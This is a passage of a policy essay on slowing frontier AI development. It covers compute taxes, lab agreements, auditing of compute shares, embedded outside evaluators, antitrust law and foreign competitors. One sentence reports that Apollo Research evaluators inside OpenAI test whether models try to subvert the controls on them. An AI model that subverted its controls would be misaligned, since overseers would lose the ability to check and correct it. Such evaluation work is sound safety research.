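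Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, but that evidence comes from much weaker systems. People who worry about losing control of AI generally expect stronger systems to be harder to make safe, which implies a high θ and favours the tax. Exempting safety research would make the tax less likely to backfire, because labs would cut performance without paying more for safety.

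The model also gives a reason to charge every lab the same rate. A small discount for one lab can make a disaster more likely, even if that lab is somewhat more careful than its rivals, because the others neglect safety to keep up. With a large enough discount, rivals could no longer compete and the favoured lab could spend heavily on safety, but this result assumes a prize of fixed size, so that a lab gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win.

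Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and they describe them as robust observations rather than strict proofs. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute alone does not look especially promising. It suggests that taxes or subsidies that depend on what a lab does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

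### How many labs are racing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar reversal, but in their model it depends on the number of competitors. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources, such as compute, between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner in expectation. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom if AGI arrives depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than a critical number.

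Extra resources lower the risk when a firm is below the critical size and still expects to gain from achieving AGI, but raise it when the firm is above that size and expects to lose. This is probably because a firm that expects to gain has more to protect, so it spends more of any extra money on safety. Firms above the critical size race anyway because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, as the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) explains in its account of the paper.

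A compute tax works in the opposite direction, by reducing what each firm can do with its money. In this model the tax always delays AGI, but it makes AGI safer on arrival only if the number of firms exceeds a critical size. Below that size, the tax leads firms to cut safety too far. The paper's abstract does not estimate the critical size for today's industry. Developers who sincerely expect AGI to be good for them imply that the industry is below it. If they are right, a tax on all their compute would raise the risk when AGI arrives.

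The risk at arrival leaves out the value of the delay, so it is not enough to judge whether the tax is worthwhile. Governments, outside researchers and the public could use the extra time to prepare. In Gan's model, half of the usual progress on safety needs no dedicated compute, so that half would continue at the same rate under any tax.

Reducing the number of competitors has a clearer effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, if the industry's total resources stay the same, having more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk. Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School that, instead of taxing or restricting resources, it can be better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to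 be more careful. A uniform tax might reduce the number of firms too, by driving out those that could not pay, but the survivors would not necessarily be the careful ones.

Commitment is another way to slow the race without making compute more expensive. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and invest more in safety, they respond by slowing down too, and all can end up better off. But in Gan's model, when one of several equal labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize for leadership is large compared with the business that each lab keeps whether it wins or not. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

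## Whether a tax or an agreement can be enforced

A tax slows only the developers who pay it, so the tax authority must be able to count the taxable compute and collect the money, though it can keep the figures secret. An agreement lasts only while its members believe that the others are keeping it, so each member must be able to convince its rivals that it is complying. The members also need a penalty that they can impose on any member that cheats.

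### Counting chips and collecting the money

Compute is easier to measure than danger or capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run and that others can verify it afterwards. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its allocation among the things inspectors could check now or in the near future.

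Labs rent many of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so a cloud company could add the tax to its invoice and pass the money to the government, much as a shop does with sales tax. *Position* gives cloud companies this job in its plan for a token tax. Cloud companies already record how much compute each client uses and whether the client is training a model or running one. But they would have an incentive to under-collect, since a tax would reduce the hours they rent out and some of them own stakes in the labs. Making them liable for any tax they failed to collect would weaken that incentive.

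The token tax comes with an audit in three stages, and the cloud company moves to a stricter stage only when the one before it fails:

1. In a black-box check, the cloud company compares the AI company's token count with its own records, without seeing inside the model. The AI company has ways to shade the count, because the same text can break into more or fewer tokens and because models do hidden reasoning that outsiders never see.
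2. If the check fails, the AI company pays a standard rate, based on the average number of tokens that its type of model uses. Norway has used standard rates of this sort against tax evasion.
3. If nobody can set a fair standard rate, auditors make a white-box audit, in which the company has to show them how the model generated its output.

*Position* concedes that only the white-box audit would work today, because researchers have not solved the technical problems of the other two.

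Much of this carries over to training, and the early stages may work better there. Training produces no tokens for sale, but the tax can fall on chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which the cloud company already counts to bill its client. If a lab rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, it uses 216 million chip-hours, and a tax of 50 cents per chip-hour comes to $108 million. The auditor doesn't need to know how many operations the chips performed, because a standard rate can assume typical output for each type of chip. This makes the tax less accurate, since a lab that gets twice as much work out of each hour pays the same amount. *Position* itself accepts that a tax on operations may be easier to audit than one on tokens.

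A tax with a threshold for each training run gives developers a reason to split a big run into pieces that fall below it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that cloud companies could probably detect such splitting, under realistic assumptions about what they can observe. A threshold on a company's total training compute for the year would remove the reason to split runs.

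Enforcement is harder when a lab owns its data centres, as Google does. *Position* would put the same duties on a company that is both landlord and tenant, but then no independent party has a second set of records. The paper identifies a similar gap where firms run freely available models on their own machines, and it suggests research on an international register of advanced chips and on checks built into the hardware. Without those, a tax office could make only a rough estimate from chip sales and electricity bills. Even Epoch AI's careful outside estimate for Google DeepMind currently has an upper end two and a half times its lower end, and a court would soon reject a tax assessment with that much uncertainty.

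### What the chips are doing

Enforcing a tax on all compute only requires counting chip-hours. Enforcing a tax on research compute, or an agreement to limit it, also requires knowing what each hour was used for, and the categories of use overlap.

One common training method has a model attempt thousands of tasks and then strengthens whatever led to success. These attempts are inference, the same operation used to serve customers. A lab's coding agents also run on inference, although they may be writing the next model's training code. Conversations with customers can become training data, so one chip-hour may both earn revenue and improve the next model. AI Futures Project adds that an outside company could use a lab's model to generate data and then sell the data back to the lab, so research would appear in the lab's accounts as a sale. The group's best guess at a remedy is for labs to agree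 not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Safety work is also hard to separate from other work, and AI Futures Project thinks a regulator who knows less than the lab would struggle to do it. The group would therefore require labs to publish their safety work. But if a lab must publish everything, its safety researchers will avoid its best production code, and their results may not apply to the models that matter. The group would let auditors approve redactions case by case. It would start with about 5 percent of compute, which is small enough to do little harm if all of it goes to capability research, and raise the share once the rules seemed to work.

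*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses the same problem for rules that depend on a model's development compute. It aims to define which activities count in a way that is practical and hard to game, and that does not discourage responsible risk management. These aims conflict, because counting the compute a lab uses to test a model for danger discourages the testing, while excluding it creates the same loophole as a tax exemption for safety research.

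### From a log to a published share

Larsen and Dean's proposal of November 2026 includes a method for showing how much of a lab's compute goes to capability research.

The lab first logs every job that runs on its chips and the GPU-hours it uses (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of AI chip). Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also keeps the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started, so that an auditor can follow a chain of automated work. For a job that runs a finished model, the log keeps the model's name, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the lab to retain their data.

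Next, the lab converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgment. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models even slightly more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experiments, generating and filtering data, training, and the lab's own use of its models for any of these. The lab also estimates how much compute sat idle because of spare chips, breakdowns or new equipment that was not yet running.

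The table below shows the results for their example of a lab that nobody has slowed. For comparison, the last column shows what a cruder tax that exempted only sales to customers would cover.

| Use of compute | Share | Capability work? | Taxed if only sales are exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | Yes | No |
| Other customer use | 19% | No | No |
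| Screening for misuse | 4% | No | Yes |
| Other research | 4% | No | Yes |
| Idle | 7% | No | Yes |

Capability work takes 66 percent in all. In the companion example, a lab under a slowdown devotes 20 percent to capability work, a little above the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose, and 51 percent to serving customers.

The lab then publishes its shares, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, gives the conversion rates between chips, and estimates the error, including discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that the lab classed as non-capability work. The lab picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, so a large, falsely labeled project has a real chance of being exposed. The auditor then verifies the report.

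Larsen and Dean do not think this basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown. Once a limit costs labs money, some will look for gaps, such as moving work outside the company or labeling it as something harmless. This can happen through small stretches of the definitions, without anybody deciding to lie. Larsen and Dean estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even when labs are under heavy pressure to find such gaps.

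If the 6 percent error means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, a lab that reports 15 percent could be using 21. On Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, that lab would move about 18 percent faster than an honest one and gain roughly two months of extra progress in a year. It would still move at only 56 percent of the speed it would reach with 66 percent of its compute, compared with 48 percent for the honest lab. The error would therefore leave most of the slowdown intact, though two months a year might be enough to worry a rival. If the 6 percent is instead a proportion of the reported figure, the lab would gain almost nothing by cheating.

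### Evaluators inside the labs

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that a credible slowdown would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable.

The first evaluators, six METR employees, now work at Anthropic with the kind of access that Amodei had promised, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where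 evaluators examine a narrow question and need approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement is looser. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside bodies, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September.

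These teams are looking for misbehaving models and weak safeguards. The tasks OpenAI has announced do not include checking how it divides its compute. Anthropic does not let even METR see customer data or model architecture, and an auditor who cannot look at customer traffic will find it hard to confirm that the traffic really comes from customers.

Secrecy is a larger obstacle, because the facts that would prove a slowdown are among those that labs guard most closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that development was going about twice as fast as a year before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative,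 saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thinks they were justified.

His reason is a good one for hiding how a lab speeds up. It is a much weaker reason to hide what share of the lab's chips are used for research, because a rival would learn little about the lab's methods from that figure. Anthropic has already published something close to that share in its stock market filing. An agreement could therefore begin with figures that one lab has already found acceptable to publish.

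Members of an agreement would still need to trust one another's evaluators. Each lab now chooses its own, and Reuters quotes experts who think this threatens the evaluators' independence. Members could appoint evaluators jointly, or let rivals' representatives take part, as AI Futures Project suggests among its options. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the labs to read the compute records that the companies already keep.

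### Tax debts, publicity and a resumed race

A lab that underpays a tax owes the difference plus a penalty, and the government can collect both without help from the lab's rivals. How well this deters cheating depends on the chance of being caught. The American civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax, so a lab that hides $100 of tax pays $175 if auditors find out. On average, hiding the tax loses money only if auditors catch it more than about 57 percent of the time.

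Enforcement too weak to collect all the revenue can still discourage a lab from speeding up, as long as the tax is large compared with what the lab stands to gain. In the invented example of the faster month, speeding up was worth 25 to the developer and the correct tax was 100. A developer that sped up and hid it would gain 25 either way, and would pay 175 if caught. It would do better not to speed up if the chance of being caught were more than one in seven. With a low tax, even honest developers would go ahead, and enforcement would only affect how much money came in.

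An agreement without a government behind it has no fines of this kind. Publicity is the mildest sanction. Larsen and Dean want labs to publish their compute shares where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers. The law's fines go up to $1 million per violation, which pays for about 45 minutes of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending on training, research and its own use of models in early 2026. Larsen and Dean therefore want the figures moved as soon as possible into financial disclosures, where a false statement can bring serious liability. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards will want to be sure that what they sign is true. These checks would not catch executives who are willing to lie, or staff who deceive their own leadership.

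These laws would punish a false report, but a lab that truthfully reported breaking the limit would face no fine, and the evaluators could not make it stop. *Who Can Say No?* observes that an outsider at most labs can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. The paper suggests that labs first publish who holds which powers, then sign a contract that gives an outsider authority to stop them, and finally come under a law. It notes that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks before statute made it binding.

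Rivals can punish a cheat without an outside enforcer by speeding up again. In the same example, if the effects add up and all three developers speed up, each gains 25 a month from its own speed and loses 30 from each of the other two, a net loss of 35 a month. If a developer starts cheating on the first of the month and the next fortnightly report exposes the cheating, the developer has gained 12.5, and about 11 days of racing cancel that gain. If exposure takes six months, the gain is 150 and the race has to last more than four months to cancel it. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities depends on the same difference in timing.

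The threat to speed up is believable because, in this example, each rival gains 25 by speeding up whatever the others do. For the same reason, the race is hard to stop once it has started. The race also punishes labs that didn't cheat. Each of them loses 35 a month, and everyone together, including the public, loses 225. A tax penalty, by contrast, moves money from the cheat to the treasury and does not penalize the other labs.

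Uncertain violations are also harder to handle under an agreement than under a tax. Suppose an audit puts a lab at 19 percent against a cap of 15, with a possible error of six points. Its rivals can let this pass, which would show every member that it can safely use 19 percent, or they can restart the race over what may be an accounting error. A tax office would bill the lab for the difference and let it dispute the bill. AI Futures Project has a similar worry about voluntary deals based on shared risk assessments. It thinks trusted assessments would let labs slow down step by step, but that a single defection could restart the race.

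Members could agree on an intermediate penalty, such as a deposit that a lab forfeits if auditors find it over the limit. Such a contract would let them match the penalty to the breach, but courts would have to enforce it and competition authorities would have to allow it.

### Records that serve both

Larsen and Dean's database would give a tax authority most of what it needs to tax research compute, because it contains the hours, chip type and purpose of each job, and the tax is a rate multiplied by hours. AI Futures Project likewise says in its classification of proposals that a government that can measure compute allocation can set a minimum or maximum for it, or tax and subsidise it. A tax on chip-hours would also help enforce an agreement, since it would create invoices and registers that auditors could check a lab's logs against.

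The published reports alone would not be enough to calculate the tax, because they give shares of compute rather than amounts. If a lab doubled its chips and kept capability research at 15 percent, it would stay within the limit and report the same share, but it would do twice as much research and owe twice as much tax.

A tax also needs sharper definitions. Larsen and Dean admit that capability work is hard to define crisply, and they think the exact line matters little as long as labs cannot do useful capability research on the wrong side of it. That may be good enough for a report that comes with a margin of error, but a company with a billion-dollar bill will contest every doubtful case. The government could borrow the standard-rate idea from the token tax and presume that all compute is research unless the lab has sold it to a customer. In the example above, this would tax 79 percent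 of the lab's compute, wrongly including 15 points that aren't research and missing 2 that are. The lab could then open its logs to claim a deduction for safety work or idle chips, so the burden of proof would fall on the lab, which has the records.

Measurement errors weaken a tax less than a cap. If a lab can hide a fixed number of hours of research compute each month, it can use those hours on top of whatever a cap allows. Under a tax, the lab still pays the full rate on the next hour it cannot hide, so it has the same reason to economise on that hour, and the hidden hours mainly reduce government revenue.

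Confidentiality would limit the use of tax records to enforce an agreement. American law generally forbids tax officials to disclose a company's return. This makes it easier for a lab to hand over detailed records, but it also keeps them from rivals who want reassurance that the lab is complying. Congress could require the tax office to publish only the share of each lab's compute used for capability research and keep the rest secret.

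Adding a token tax would give auditors another check. A limit on capability research tempts a lab to pass off research as customer service, while a token tax tempts it to report fewer sales than it made. A lab subject to both would owe tax on every sale it invented. *Position* is open to combining a token tax with a tax on operations, but its token tax covers only final consumers, so a false sale to another business would go untaxed. Extending the tax to business customers would close that gap, but it would also tax the ordinary use of AI that the limit on research is meant to leave alone.

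## Antitrust law and the risk of a cartel

An agreement among developers to slow down needs firm commitments, shared information and a penalty for cheating. In an American court, each of these would help to prove that rivals had conspired against their customers. A vaguer agreement would be legally safer but would slow them less.

### Condemned outright, or weighed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

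Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking about motives or effects. If two bakeries agree to bake no more than 100 loaves a day each, they lose once the plaintiff proves the agreement, even if the price of bread never rose. Courts treat price fixing and dividing up customers the same way. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Two bakeries that build a flour mill together can try to show that it made bread cheaper.

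A pact to slow AI development resembles a limit on output, because it delays products that customers would otherwise get. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the court's choice of legal test to decide the case, since no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court sees as only a limit on output. The firm also sees a big difference between labs agreeing to slow capabilities and labs jointly funding safety research while each sets its own timetable.

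The labs would have some arguments for the more lenient test, the rule of reason. The Supreme Court has declined to condemn arrangements outright when judges had little experience with them, or when a product could not exist without some cooperation, as in a sports league that needs common rules. A limit on research also differs from a limit on output, because a lab that moves chips from research to customers can sell more of its current product.

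Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good, so a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous. Amodei's case for pacing is close to that argument. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside any transaction. But a lab would still risk years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue whatever federal officials decide.

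The labs' antitrust risk depends on how their agreement is designed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs stop work on a type of model after it fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
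| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one fails | Lower, but one lab's failure still halts its rivals |
| Legal requirement | The law orders the pause | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

### What the research act protects

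Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for competitors who do research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint ventures for experiments, testing, production and the exchange of research findings. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason. Members that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

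Two labs that signed a contract to design safety tests together would probably qualify. The act does not protect members who restrict what they sell, divide up a market, or swap information about prices and costs that the venture does not reasonably need. Felstead concludes that the act may not cover a development pause.

A lab could argue that a cap on research compute restricts research, not sales. This argument has some force for a cap, but hardly any for a minimum time between releases. The act was also written for companies that do research together, so a judge may find it odd to apply it to companies that agree to do less research.

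### A safe harbour, or a moat

A safe harbour is a rule that protects defined conduct from liability. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues for one on the grounds that fear of a lawsuit can stop useful cooperation even when the labs would win in court. It suggests that Congress amend the research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. Each limit would be temporary, open to review and tied to a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Congress could also copy its 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats, but that model is better suited to sharing warnings than to limiting the pace of development.

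The government could act faster without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies were working on new guidelines by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked for the new guidelines to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter to learn whether the department would be likely to challenge a particular plan.

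Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But a waiver that covered only conversations would leave the labs exposed to antitrust liability as soon as they agreed on a limit. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill.

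Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", the phrase in Koenig's headline. His point is that regulation keeps newcomers out while the exemption lets existing companies stop competing. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

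In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would suit companies that lose money, because they could spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. The article compares the plan to the cartels that the American government helped industries form during the Great Depression, and to the railways' campaign for published rates, which prevented them from secretly undercutting one another.

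The railway comparison is apt because published research shares would similarly expose a lab that secretly sped up. But saving money on training doesn't prove that the labs are acting in bad faith. If the danger is real, an agreement that also saves its members money is more likely to last. The important question for the public is whether the labs would limit their coordination to research.

Other current and former officials think the labs need no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet with any lab that had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's Antitrust Division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Both positions apply better to sharing warnings about dangerous models than to agreeing on the pace of development, and Mondaq cautions that a coordinated slowdown may raise greater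 concerns. The labs' positions differ too. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the experts' answers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would reduce what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety, but argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).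 Their wording echoes the engineers' case.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. They point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But the Supreme Court has held that competitors who act alike without an agreement do not break Section 1, and nobody specified a pace in September. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier also makes it harder to show that subscribers have lost anything. A signed limit with auditors and penalties would remove most of these difficulties for future plaintiffs.

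The case also shows that official guidance can give the labs little protection. The Justice Department can tell a company in a favorable letter what the department will do, and a judge may find the letter persuasive, but only a statute could stop subscribers from suing.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether rivals who agree to slow new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers had shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public.

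The sharpest answer came from an expert who warned that if judges or officials may weigh safety against a loss of competition, they will soon be asked to weigh other social goals the same way. That expert therefore wanted guidance, which officials can withdraw when it goes out of date. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers do not measure opinion in the profession, but they suggest that even lawyers who see a use for cooperation would be reluctant to let Congress write the exemption.

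### Would customers pay more?

An agreement to slow research would not directly raise the price of today's models, and might lower it by freeing chips to serve customers. But customers would wait longer for better, cheaper models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens in early 2025, while its stronger successor cost $1.25 that August.

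Whether the leaders could also raise prices depends on the competitors behind them. Goldstein and Salib argue that competing at the frontier is expensive but following it is cheap. They cite an estimate that the training cost of a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a follower that spends much less ends up only a little behind. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which cost just over $5 million to train and far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million.

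Those figures leave out the experiments that come before a final run, which account for most of labs' research spending. Goldstein and Salib reply that the experiments need to be done only once and that anyone can now copy the result. Their reply holds for published methods but is weaker for methods that a lab keeps secret.

A slowdown would help the followers catch up. Suppose they are four months behind, as the best downloadable models were in early 2026, and the leaders halve their pace while the followers keep theirs. The gap would shrink by half a month every month and close in eight months. A cartel that cannot keep out newcomers for longer than that has little power over prices. It would also do little to limit the danger, because the followers would soon be building what the leaders had agreed to postpone.

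Concerns about safety and monopoly therefore favor different rules for newcomers. An agreement that lets newcomers stay out protects customers but loses control over frontier development. If a law makes newcomers join, the slowdown lasts longer, but the leading developers become harder to displace.

How much a limit hinders competition depends on its form. Under Larsen and Dean's cap of 15 percent of compute, and using Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 261,000 H100 chips for capability research and SpaceXAI about 92,000. A newcomer with 150,000 chips could use 22,500. Because the percentage is the same for every lab, the cap preserves their ranking unless one buys chips faster than the rest. If the cap bound only the established labs, the newcomer could put 100,000 chips into research and overtake SpaceXAI. A cap set as a fixed amount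 of compute would narrow the gap between the leaders, and the biggest lab would have the most reason to refuse it.

Regular talks about pace could also spread to other subjects. Labs that know one another's release dates can guess when a rival will cut its prices. Auditors could limit this by telling rivals only whether each lab complied or what share of its compute went to research, and by keeping launch plans and customer data confidential.

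### What environmental agreements show

Competitors have long sought permission to cooperate for the benefit of people outside their market, most often to protect the environment. European authorities have assessed several such agreements, with mixed results.

In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe agree to stop producing the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. In 2015, the Dutch competition authority took a less favorable view of a plan to replace the cheapest supermarket chicken with chicken raised in somewhat better conditions. It found that shoppers valued the improvements at 82 cents a kilogram, while the plan would cost them 1.46 euros.

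The closest parallel to an agreement to limit technology is a case about diesel cars. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros. The two companies and Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement, had coordinated the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Although they did not fix car prices, they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

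In *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017), the economists Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel model firms that first invest in making their products greener and then choose output or prices. Customers in the model value greener products. When firms coordinate their investment, they invest less and customers are worse off. When they coordinate only prices or output, they invest more, and customers may even gain if the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap.

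A simplified version with invented figures shows the mechanism. Two firms sell similar products. Customers will pay up to 100 for the first unit of each product, plus 1 for every point of quality the firm adds. Each further unit a firm sells lowers its own price by 1 and its rival's by 0.5. Adding v points of quality costs 2v², and production is free.

| What the two firms decide together | Quality each adds | Price |
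|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9 | 44.8 |
| Investment in quality | 8.7 | 43.5 |
| How much to sell | 14.3 | 57.1 |
| Both | 9.1 | 54.5 |

When a firm decides alone how much to invest, it counts the customers it would win from its rival as a gain. Two firms that decide together do not, because customers who move from one to the other are no gain to the pair, so they invest about a quarter less. If the firms instead coordinate sales, they earn more profit on each customer, so they compete harder on quality to win customers.

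The result is discouraging for environmental agreements, because the public wants the investment that the firms cut, but it is close to what supporters of a slowdown in capability research want. An agreement on research alone reduces research and leaves prices slightly lower, although customers still lose because the lower price doesn't make up for the worse product. Price fixing would raise prices by about a quarter and speed up research. It slightly increases research even when the firms also coordinate their research. A government that allowed a slowdown would therefore have a safety reason, as well as the usual one, to keep prosecuting price fixing.

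The same model gives a reason to worry about joint decisions on safety spending. If customers choose a lab partly because its models are safe, each lab gains by being safer than its rivals, and an agreement on how much to spend could remove that incentive, as it did for clean exhaust. Gan's model includes an opposite effect, because a catastrophe at one lab ruins the others, so each lab's caution benefits its rivals. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of harm. Labs acting together have good reason to prevent a disaster that would end the industry, but less reason to compete over ordinary defects. An agreement that set only a minimum for safety work, and left each lab free to do more, would avoid much of the problem.

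### What a tax solves and what it leaves

A compute tax does not violate Section 1 because it involves no agreement between competitors. Each lab pays the government and decides for itself how much research to do, without having to tell the others anything. The labs could also ask for the tax together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly lobby for a law even when it would hurt their rivals. A legal cap on research compute has the same advantage. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace them.

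A tax would then remove only half of Ferguson's objection. It needs no antitrust exemption, but it can still protect the leading companies from competition. Google can pay it out of the profits of its other businesses, while a start-up has to raise the money from investors. A high threshold would spare most start-ups until they came close to the frontier, which is when they would begin to threaten the leaders. The companies with the most lobbyists would also have the most influence over the threshold and which kinds of research were exempt.

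A tax on training compute does not reduce the market power that labs already have, and it can increase that power by driving out weaker competitors. The remaining labs could pass part of the tax on to customers, who would then pay more while fewer companies developed AI more slowly. Because a tax does not forbid private deals, antitrust officials would still have to watch for labs privately agreeing to slow down, which the tax was meant to make unnecessary.

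## Developers abroad who pay no tax and sign no agreement

Neither an American tax on training compute nor an agreement among American labs would apply to Moonshot, a Beijing company. According to Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July 2026. Under either approach, foreign developers can catch up while American labs hold back, or American labs can move their training abroad.

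### Three channels

Where a lab trains its models matters mostly under a tax. A training run doesn't have to be near its customers, so a lab can rent chips wherever they are cheapest. Suppose an hour of chip time costs $3 in the United States and a tax raises that to $6. A lab that can rent the same hour in Malaysia for $4 saves $2 by moving, without shrinking the run.

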